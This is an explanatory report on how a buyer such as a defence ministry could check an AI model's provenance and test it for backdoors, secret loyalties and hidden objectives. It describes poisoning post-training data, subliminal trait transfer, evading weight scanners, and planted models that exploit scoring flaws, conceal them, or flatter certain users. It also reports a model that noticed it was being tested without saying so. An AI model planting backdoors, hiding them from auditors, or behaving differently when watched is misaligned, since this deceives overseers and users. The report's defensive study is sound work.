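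Proving fine-tuning may become practical sooner. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) restricts training to a small set of add-on weights. It reports that proving takes 17 to 31 seconds per step and that checking the finished proof takes less than a fifth of a second. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take roughly two to four days to prove. To make this possible, the method approximates some of the usual arithmetic, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text. The figures deserve some caution because much of the paper's introduction is about unrelated subjects, such as sensing people's movements through Wi-Fi.

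The mathematics behind these proofs is well tested, so an attacker would look for mistakes in the software. If the translation into equations omits a necessary equation, the developer can produce a proof that passes verification even though the statement it proves is false. Cryptocurrency projects that use zero-knowledge proofs have had to repair flaws of this kind. The ministry would need specialists to examine the translation, and to examine it again whenever the developer changed its training method.

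### A faithful record of a poisoned run

None of these checks would stop the engineer who added 300 poisoned code reviews to the post-training data with her colleague's approval. A trusted execution environment would sign the hash of a dataset that included her reviews. An auditor who repeated the segment would train on the same reviews and get the same backdoor, with identical weights if the repetition was exact. A zero-knowledge proof would correctly show that the approved dataset produced the weights, but it would also keep the dataset secret, so the auditor couldn't read the reviews.

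If an altered library had instead mixed the reviews in during training, as in the example based on Thompson's compiler, repeating the segment would reveal a discrepancy. An auditor who used the approved dataset and a clean, independently compiled copy of the library would get different weights. Repeating a segment can therefore reveal training data missing from the record, but not poison in data that the record correctly lists.

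The checks would still make it harder to hide the poison later. Once a processor has signed the dataset's hash, or an auditor has reproduced the weights from the dataset, the developer can't pass off a cleaned-up copy to investigators as the original. Anyone who then searches the data for poison can be fairly confident that the model was trained on those files.

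## Tracing the data and the earlier models behind the weights

A signed dataset hash lets investigators confirm which files a developer trained on, but it doesn't identify who wrote the contents. A frontier model's training data may have millions of writers, and some of them are other AI models.

The developer can tell the ministry more about the origins of some kinds of data than others. For a crawled web page, it can record the address and the date, which identify the site but often not the author. For a licensed collection, it has a contract with a named publisher. Conversations with users come from accounts, which people can open under false names. If another model wrote the text, the developer can log the model and the prompt, but the ministry then has to ask who built that model.

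Many developers also use datasets that others assembled, which are often poorly documented. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins and found in 2023 that popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of them. Such an audit can correct the record of who compiled a dataset and on what terms, but this one did not look for poisoned data.

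The ministry can't fill the gaps by working backwards from the weights either. Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that tests on a finished model can't reliably show whether a particular record was in its training data.

### What the EU's public summary leaves out

The most detailed public account of a model's data will often be the summary that the EU's AI Act requires. The European Commission's template for it, published in July 2025, covers both pre-training and post-training. A developer must name its crawlers and the large public datasets it used, and list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer. The developer must also say whether it used licensed collections, users' data or synthetic data. If a model on the market generated the synthetic data, the developer must name that model, which gives the ministry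 a partial list of earlier models.

The rest is less useful for finding an attacker. Someone who needs to plant only 250 documents can use an obscure website among the 90% of domains that the developer doesn't list. In the template, developers give the amount of data only in broad bands, the highest of which for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". They don't have to name the firms that labelled the data or provide hashes, without which the ministry can't tie the summary to a particular set of weights. These gaps are understandable, because the Commission wrote the template mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

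### Who labels the data

Most of what the public knows about labelling comes from journalists. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had sent text passages to Sama, a San Francisco firm whose workers in Kenya labelled them to help train a filter for toxic content. In such cases the developer contracts with the firm, which may recruit through a subsidiary or a platform for freelancers. Each company may know only the next one in the chain, and a freelancer could let somebody else use their account.

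An attacker may be able to tamper with labelling without becoming a labeller. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of the largest labelling firms, kept project documents for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Scale then disabled public sharing. There appears to be no evidence that anyone abused the access, but a person who rewrote the grading instructions could have changed the work of many honest labellers at once.

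A buyer normally sees none of this, because labelling firms keep their client lists confidential and developers rarely name their suppliers. The ministry could ask the developer for a list of the firms and their subcontractors, and for a worker's identifier on every example. It could also ask the developer to send the same sample of tasks to two unconnected firms and investigate where their answers differ. This would work for grading, which has only a few possible answers, but less well for code reviews, because two honest experts would write them differently.

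### Credentials for a dataset

Once a developer has its data, it can at least record exactly what the data was. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, developed "content credentials" to record where photographs and videos came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies them to datasets and models. A credential is a signed record that contains a file's hash and lists the file's "ingredients". For a dataset spread over many files, one top-level credential lists them all. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data. Each checkpoint can list the previous checkpoint and the data used since, so an auditor can trace a model back through its versions.

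C2PA presents credentials as protection against data poisoning, but like any signature they catch only changes that somebody makes after signing.

The developer can also commit to its data without publishing it. It hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Changing any document changes the final hash. With a billion documents, the developer needs to show only about 30 hashes to prove that a particular document was in the set. The fine-tuning system by Akgül and colleagues adds counters that limit how much each source contributes, so a developer could prove that no labelling firm supplied more than, say, 5% of the examples. Such a limit would hinder an attack like Phantom Transfer, which needed a large share of the dataset, but 250 poisoned documents would fit easily within it.

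### Why reading a sample is not enough

If the developer lets an auditor read the data, the auditor still has to find the poison. Suppose there are 250 poisoned documents among one billion, and the auditor reads a random fraction *f* of the total. The chance of missing all 250 is about

(1 − f)²⁵⁰

An auditor must read about 1.2% of the documents, or about 12 million, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that is poisoned. At a minute each, that would take one person more than a century of full-time work. Software can read faster, but it has the same difficulty as a human in deciding what counts as suspicious.

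Post-training data looks easier to check. If 300 of 100,000 examples are poisoned code reviews, a sample of about 1,000 has the same 95% chance of including at least one, and one person could read it in two or three days. But both estimates assume that the reader recognises every poisoned example. If the reader spots only one in ten, the samples must grow to about 120 million and 10,000. If each example looks innocent on its own, as in Phantom Transfer, even reading all of them may not help.

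The ministry therefore gains more from controlling what enters the dataset than from inspecting it afterwards. A developer can't vet everyone who writes for the web, but it chooses every source of post-training data. It can refuse any batch without a named supplier, a hash and an approver who had no part in making it. This reduces the number of people who could poison the data, though a trusted supplier still could.

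Forethought suggests special care with data that a developer generates partway through training. An attacker with access to the half-trained model could fine-tune a copy to be secretly loyal and calculate how its weights differ from the original's. The attacker could then search for harmless-looking text that would push the original's weights in the same direction. Nobody appears to have carried out this attack on a frontier model, but experiments suggest that meaningless data can pass on a trait.

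### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) described the effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a "teacher" model to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

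The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student with the same weights can best imitate those picks by learning the same shift, which brings the preference with it. When Blank and colleagues removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Other models represent the same animal differently, so training them on the teacher's numbers transfers little of the preference.

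Later experiments gave conflicting results on how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they trained a small set of add-on weights, a common shortcut known as LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the model's standing instructions. One student model, trained with instructions that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about animals when given those instructions, but in only 1% when the instructions called it Qwen. Nief and colleagues conclude that these limits make the effect an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. An attacker might find the dependence on instructions useful, though, because a preference that appears only under certain instructions works much like a backdoor.

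Four months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect when training all the weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, though it was usually far weaker. A student passed their test only if it named the target animal more readily than every student in a comparison group. Among copies of the teacher's own model, 97% of students passed, and the typical one became 35 percentage points more likely to name the animal. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% passed and the typical gain was 0.8 points. Most of these models had only 160 million weights, so the figures may not carry over to frontier models.

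Tang and colleagues also tested a method that developers increasingly use in post-training, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only scores each possible next word. It passed on the teacher's preferences with less training than the number lists needed, and a few hundred distinct texts gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000. An auditor who read those texts would find nothing from the teacher, because the teacher contributed only the scores, so the developer would have to record which model did the scoring.

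Detection has improved. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the hidden trait of nearly every student model they examined, using only the model's weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates subliminal learning in eight more kinds of task and presents a way to block it without making the student worse at the task.

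The traits passed on in all these experiments were simple, mostly a liking for an animal. Nobody seems to have passed on anything as specific as a tendency to overlook one security flaw. But the ministry still has reason to ask which models wrote or scored the post-training data, and to look most closely at earlier versions of the same model. Those are the most likely to share its base, and ordinary developers use them routinely. A different base doesn't fully protect a model, since Phantom Transfer used ordinary sentences and worked across model families.

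### Products that didn't name their base model

A supplier may not volunteer this information. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular coding tool, launched its own model, Composer 2. Users soon spotted references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor also used Kimi for the next version, Composer 2.5, and has not disclosed that model's additional training data.

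Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with Kimi, the base model for Composer 2. But a ministry that wanted a code reviewer from a domestic company could have bought Composer 2 without knowing that a foreign laboratory had done the first part of its training. Kimi's quarter share of the training is a poor measure of the risk, because a backdoor in the base model might survive any amount of later training on clean code.

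The second case is still disputed. On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely the weights vary in each layer of a model's attention mechanism, the part that relates words to each other, and compared how this spread rises and falls from the first layer to the last in different models. The Pangu and Qwen patterns had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

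Huawei's laboratory replied the next day that it had not based Pangu on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It was unclear who the accusers were, and their analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where they had posted it. They had also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code, according to zhangxinyue (2025). The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which many companies do legitimately, but it doesn't show where the weights came from.

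The statistical evidence has since weakened. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tried several such tests on pairs of open-weight models. The test used against Huawei correctly gave high scores to models that shared a base, but its scores for unrelated models overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series. A high correlation can therefore have causes other than copied weights. This doesn't clear Huawei, but the ministry would want a test with a known false-alarm rate before it rejected a supplier.

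### Testing for a shared ancestor

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) designed such a test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, and anyone who holds both sets of weights can run it. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units. Their order is arbitrary, because shuffling them and rewiring the connections to match leaves the model's answers unchanged. If one model descends from another, the order usually carries over, so the 50th unit of one resembles the 50th unit of the other. Two models trained from separate random starts have no particular reason to match in this way. The test pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and checks whether the two orders agree. The tester can calculate the chance of a false alarm exactly, whatever data the models were trained on.

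Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that resists this by realigning the units first. It also works on models of different designs, but its false-alarm rate is no longer exact.

If the supplier sells only access to a model, the ministry has to trace the model's origins from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) counts how often two models choose the same next word and compares the result with the agreement between unrelated models. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) selects multiple-choice questions to which the suspected parent consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model doesn't give, then checks whether the model being tested repeats those errors. Scholars also use shared errors to work out which medieval manuscript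 a scribe copied.

Similar answers can mislead, however. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that independently trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. The paper's own test uses the fact that a model retains recent training data slightly better than older data. A descendant will therefore favour documents that came late in the parent's training. If the parent's developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model can favour those documents only by chance.

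None of these tests is designed to identify a stronger model whose answers the developer used for training, a practice called distillation. Distillation is common, and major AI companies have repeatedly reported large-scale cases, as Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. The ministry's supplier might therefore name its base model correctly and still leave out another company's model whose answers it trained on.

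Rawat and colleagues can sometimes identify the teacher, the model whose answers were used to train a student model. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and score each answer by its probability under the student. This score alone mostly picks the candidate that writes the most predictable text, so they subtract the score that an earlier version of the student gives the same answer. The candidate whose answers show the largest increase in score should be the true teacher.

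| Test | What the tester needs | Reported result | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | Both sets of weights, in the same design | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 | Shuffled units; it also treats a distilled model as unrelated |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The parent's training data in order; word probabilities from the suspect | Strong evidence for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models | A parent developer that won't share its data |
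| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from the suspect, the parent and unrelated models | Found 80–90% of derived models; 90–95% of its matches were right | Heavy retraining; unrelated models with similar data |
| Zhang and colleagues | The parent's word probabilities; answers from the suspect | Found 87.8% of related pairs with 1% false alarms | A provider that recognises the test questions and changes the answers |
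| Rawat and colleagues | Word probabilities from the student and an earlier version; answers from candidate teachers | Named the right teacher for all 19 students they trained | Several teachers, or no suitable earlier version |

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high if the ministry is searching for an unknown parent. If it compares an entirely original model with 100 possible parents, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It would be better for the ministry to have the supplier name the base model and every teacher model in the contract, then test those claims one at a time. The ministry could also test for a few excluded models, such as DeepSeek's. If it found a match that the supplier had not declared, it would have grounds to demand the training records, but it should run a second kind of test before accusing anyone of lying.

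## Testing the finished weights for hidden behaviour

Even if the supplier names every earlier model correctly, one of those models may have passed on a backdoor that no record mentions. The ministry can look for such a backdoor in the finished model without relying on the developer's records.

How much a sensitive user can learn about hidden behaviour depends on its access. With an ordinary account, it can only ask the model questions and read the answers. If it has the weights, its engineers can also observe the model's internal activity, compare it with related models and control the exact text it receives. If they have the training data, they can search for the examples that taught the behaviour. When Lamerton and Roger tried both, searching the data worked better than questioning the model.

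Asking the model questions is, alone, a poor way to find a trigger that the tester has to guess. If the trigger is three words from a list of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 questions a second would take about 32 years.

The ministry knows its own naming conventions, which gives it an advantage over other testers. It could take several hundred programs with known security flaws, prepare one version of each with its own naming conventions and another with neutral names, and compare how often the model finds the flaw. A large gap would be a good reason to investigate, though unusual names might also confuse a model that nobody had tampered with.

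The trigger could also be something else about the ministry. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the triggers included a city named in the standing instructions, a block of network addresses and a request in formal language. An evaluator elsewhere could ask thousands of questions without supplying the ministry's network address. The ministry should therefore repeat any outside test in the setting where it will use the model.

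### What cryptographers have proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one.

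An attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier if the tester can only submit inputs and see the resulting decisions. The attacker adds a step that checks each input for a valid digital signature and changes the decision if it finds one. To find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, the tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers consider infeasible. A tester who could read the classifier's code might notice the extra step.

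The result for testers who have the weights is more surprising but covers fewer models. It applies to two simple kinds of network, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, whose training starts with a large set of random numbers. The attacker draws those numbers from a subtly skewed distribution, then trains on the client's data as instructed. Even with the weights and the training data, the tester can't detect the skew without solving a problem that researchers believe no efficient program can solve. The problem is Continuous Learning With Errors for random Fourier features and sparse principal component analysis for networks with a single hidden layer. Both involve recognising a faint hidden pattern in random-looking numbers, and in sparse principal component analysis the pattern depends on only a few of many variables.

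An auditor who confirmed every step of the training run would miss this backdoor too, unless they had supplied the random numbers or had proof that the developer drew them fairly.

None of this proves that somebody could hide such a backdoor in a large language model trained the way developers train them today. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that later researchers have extended the proofs to some larger image models and, for one class of deep networks, to testers with unlimited computing power. But all these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. An engineer who can only add training examples has less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument that someone with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn to recognise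 from examples.

The theorem therefore matters most if the ministry suspects the developer, or an insider who can replace the weights. Under the theorem's assumptions, no efficient test can catch every backdoor, but a test might still catch most of those that real attackers plant.

### Investigators against planted behaviours

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Asking the model outright never worked under realistic conditions, as Lamerton and Roger note, but tools that examine the model's internal activity could recover the objective.

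Human teams can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built an AI investigator and 56 models for it to investigate. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

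The investigator, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of attempts succeeded, and the best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had a second model write many openings, which the tested model continued as raw text, outside the usual chat format. A commercial service may not give customers that much control over the input.

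Tools that examined the models' internal activity did worse than this. One altered that activity to make a model more honest, but this often made models admit faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%. The hardest models to test were those that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. For these, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

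Sometimes a tool provided the right clue but the investigator didn't use it. For example, some of the models cheated on programming tests. One tool detected internal activity related to the format of such tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have done better.

One planted behaviour closely resembled the ministry's problem because it appeared only for certain users. When the user was an Anthropic researcher, the models gave nothing but positive feedback. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When another tool made the models write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on the versions with the weaker training against confession. The ministry could have its code reviewer write user requests in the same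 way and check whether they contain the ministry's naming conventions.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment did not measure how often the investigator would accuse a clean one.

Secret loyalties have been harder to find. Lamerton and Roger questioned their models in five ways, collecting 30 answers for each. Even when the testers knew which politician the loyalty favoured, their best result on any model was 17%. These methods raised no false alarms on the three original models. But an automated auditor that knew everything about the loyalty drew apparently loyal answers from the smallest original model in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the version that had the loyalty.

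Testers can guard against such false alarms by repeating the questions with other politicians' names. In one comparison, the model showed loyalty to the right politician in 18% of its answers and to each of four others in 4% to 8%. In principle, the ministry could do this for every plausible beneficiary. With 200 beneficiaries, 50 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, it would need 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search prohibitive, though a defence ministry might be willing to pay for one of this size. Even then, if a loyalty appeared in one conversation in 50, any given set of 20 would have about a two-in-three chance of missing it.

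### Reading a trigger from the weights

If the ministry has the weights, it may be able to extract the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. Models memorise some of their training data, so the scanner tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples. It then looks for phrases that recur in them and ranks those phrases by how they affect the model's output and attention mechanism.

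*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that wrote insecure code, which is closer to what worries the ministry. The models had at most 14 billion weights. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

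The scanner can't examine a model that the ministry can access only through a service. It also doesn't repair flagged models, so the main option is to discard them, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

A tester doesn't always need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off a backdoor. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but they would have helped an investigator narrow the search. An attacker can make this harder by training the model to ignore phrases similar to the trigger.

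Khilar searches for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method starts with a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from, and subtracts one set of weights from the other. A formula then gives every token in the vocabulary a score, *s*, for how strongly the changes in the early layers act on it. Ordinary fine-tuning also produces high scores for some tokens, so Khilar calculates the same scores for a few clean fine-tuned models and compares:

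z = (s − μ) / σ

Here μ is the token's average score in the clean models, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much that score normally varies. The token with the highest z is the best candidate. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

The method recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and a version designed for detection flagged none of six clean models. Khilar then tried to defeat the method by adding a training penalty that kept the trigger's score low while the model learned the backdoor. This hid the trigger every time without weakening the backdoor.

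The ministry would also need a base model it trusts. The method would therefore suit a small company's fine-tuned version of a well-known model. If the ministry suspects the developer that trained the base model, it has no trusted base model to subtract.

Hidden behaviour may be harder to detect from the weights of larger models. Khilar cites a method for recognising poisoned add-on weights that scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on models with 7 billion. A perfect score is 1.00, and guessing would score 0.5. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

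### What interpretability tools can be relied on to do

A tester can watch for signs of misbehaviour inside the model while it works, instead of looking for the trigger. In 2024, Anthropic researchers used probes, simple formulas applied to a model's internal activity, on models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. The probes separated imminent misbehaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly. Lamerton and Roger say it is unclear whether such probes would work on models trained to deceive under adversarial conditions.

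Gaperon-8B is an open model with a harmless backdoor, planted in pre-training, that makes it switch from English to French after a Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that language probes classified the internal activity as English well into the model's later layers. A monitor looking for signs of French in those layers would have missed the backdoor.

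Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One describes a snapshot of activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information. In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, AI investigators with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the training data.

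Anthropic also used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach reports signs of this on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark. A backdoored model that recognised a test might behave well until the test was over. The tool's descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer examined, so Dubach advises auditors to confirm them by other means.

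In Anthropic's latest assessment, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that the company's interpretability team had moved from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could pay off within 18 months. Tools that turn a network's activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are increasingly needed because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

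The ministry could ask its supplier for the results of such tools. If the model is closed, only the supplier could run them. An alarming result would deserve investigation, but the absence of one would be fairly weak evidence that the model had no hidden behaviour.

### Why a real backdoor may be harder to find

Nearly all these tests used behaviours that researchers had planted, usually with a short round of fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A behaviour that an attacker introduced gradually over a long training run might leave a fainter trace. Average success in their tests also varied widely with the training method, from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which group a real attacker's model would resemble.

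A real attacker can also study the published tests and adjust the backdoor until the tests miss it. Khilar, an independent researcher, did this with a scanner Khilar had designed. An intelligence service could presumably do the same with Microsoft's scanner.

The ministry has some advantages over the AuditBench investigator, which had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens. The ministry could spend months on one model and combine several methods. It also knows its own systems, which narrows the search for triggers aimed at it.

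### Training an unknown backdoor away

The ministry might try to remove a backdoor without finding it first by training the model further on good behaviour, but that failed in *Sleeper Agents*. Lamerton and Roger point out that training against deliberately provoked bad behaviour can even teach a model to hide a backdoor instead of losing it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that attackers can make signature-based backdoors survive further training.

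More specialised methods have had some success. In latent adversarial training, the trainer disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version made backdoor removal more effective in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a known backdoor, then using the internal mechanisms it shares with the unknown backdoor to remove the unknown one.

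Removing the part of a model that causes a hidden behaviour is difficult if the model also uses that part for other things. *LLM Forensics* (2026) cites evidence that Gaperon's triggers work through components the model already uses for language, so removing them could damage the model's French. Finding weights associated with a trigger may not be enough to remove the backdoor. When Khilar reset every weight the method had scanned, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

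The ministry would also have trouble telling whether a treatment had worked. Researchers can check by entering the trigger before and after the treatment, but the ministry doesn't know the trigger. Further training would change the weights, so they would no longer match the developer's signed hash, and the ministry would have to repeat its earlier tests.

It may be easier to change what the model receives. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that adding random noise to an input can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes are, though an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it. The ministry could similarly replace every variable and file name with a neutral one before the model reviews the code. This would probably disable a trigger based on naming conventions, even if nobody had found it, but not one based on the structure of the code or the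 ministry's network address.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the ministry estimates a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor, and its test finds 70% of backdoors. Both figures are invented. Out of 10,000 such models, 100 would have a backdoor and the test would miss 30 of them. If the test never flagged a clean model, 9,930 models would pass, including those 30. A pass therefore lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 30/9,930, about 0.3%.

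False alarms hardly affect that figure, but they matter a great deal when a model fails. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, it would flag 495 clean models and 70 with a backdoor, so only about 12% of flagged models would have one. If the test also suggested a trigger, the ministry could check a failure by entering the trigger and seeing what the model did, but it has no equivalent way to confirm a pass.

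The conclusion depends as much on the starting estimate as on the test. If the ministry had intelligence that a foreign service had recruited someone at the developer, it might start with a 20% chance of a backdoor, and a pass on the same test would lower that only to about 7%. Repeating the test would add little, because it would probably miss the same backdoors.

The 70% also applies only to backdoors like those used to measure it. If the test found just 10% of secret loyalties, a pass would lower a 1% chance of one to about 0.9%. If an attacker had run the same test before delivery and adjusted the model until it passed, the test would almost certainly miss the backdoor, and a pass would leave the ministry's estimate at about 1%.

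## Combining the evidence and deciding whether to rely on the model

Because a clean test proves so little, the ministry must also rely on signatures, logs, vetting records and audits when it decides. Engineers combine this kind of mixed evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its supporting evidence and remaining assumptions. The best-known kind is the safety case, which Britain introduced for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

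### Building the case

The ministry starts with a top claim that names a model, a use and a setting. It then divides that claim into sub-claims narrow enough for evidence to support. The eight claims in its requirement would work as sub-claims. In the strict version of this method, set out in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the sub-claims must together imply the claim above them. This usually requires an extra "side claim" that the list of sub-claims is complete.

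In the ministry's case something is missing, because all eight claims could hold while an approved dataset contained poison. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing such a gap into the case as a claim with no evidence under it, so that nobody forgets it. Part of the case might look like this:

- Top claim: the weights with hash H are acceptable for reviewing the ministry's code on its own servers.
  - Sub-claim: the developer released these weights. Evidence: a valid signature over H.
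  - Sub-claim: only approved data entered post-training. Evidence: an inventory with hashes and named approvers.
  - Side claim: the approved data contained no poison. Evidence: none that would settle it.
  - Assumption: the ministry's own checking software works.

Evidence supports a claim only if it would be less likely to turn up were the claim false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend thinking about this with a measure such as Kemeny and Oppenheim's:

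(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c))

Here P(e|c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|¬c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A valid signature scores almost 1 for the claim that the developer released the file, because a forger could hardly produce one. It scores 0 for the claim that the data was clean, because the signature would be valid either way. If a test finds 70% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, a pass scores 0.52 for the claim that the model has no backdoor. If the same test finds only 10% of secret loyalties, a pass scores about 0.03 for the claim that the model has no secret loyalty.

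Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers, and they set no pass mark. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied their method to the risk of a model helping cyberattackers, concludes that practitioners must choose their own thresholds. The ministry should choose its thresholds before it sees the results. It should also expect its overall confidence to fall as the number of claims grows. If it were 95% sure of each of eight independent claims, it would be only about 66% sure that all eight were true (0.95⁸).

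The next step is to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. A log entry with only one approver would contradict a claim that every change had at least two. A test report on the previous version of the model would leave a claim about the current version unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby propose having a separate team argue the opposite case, which here is that someone did corrupt the model. That team needs to find only one credible way it could have happened. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why reviewers dismissed each doubt and what they assumed, so that others can reopen it if those assumptions change.

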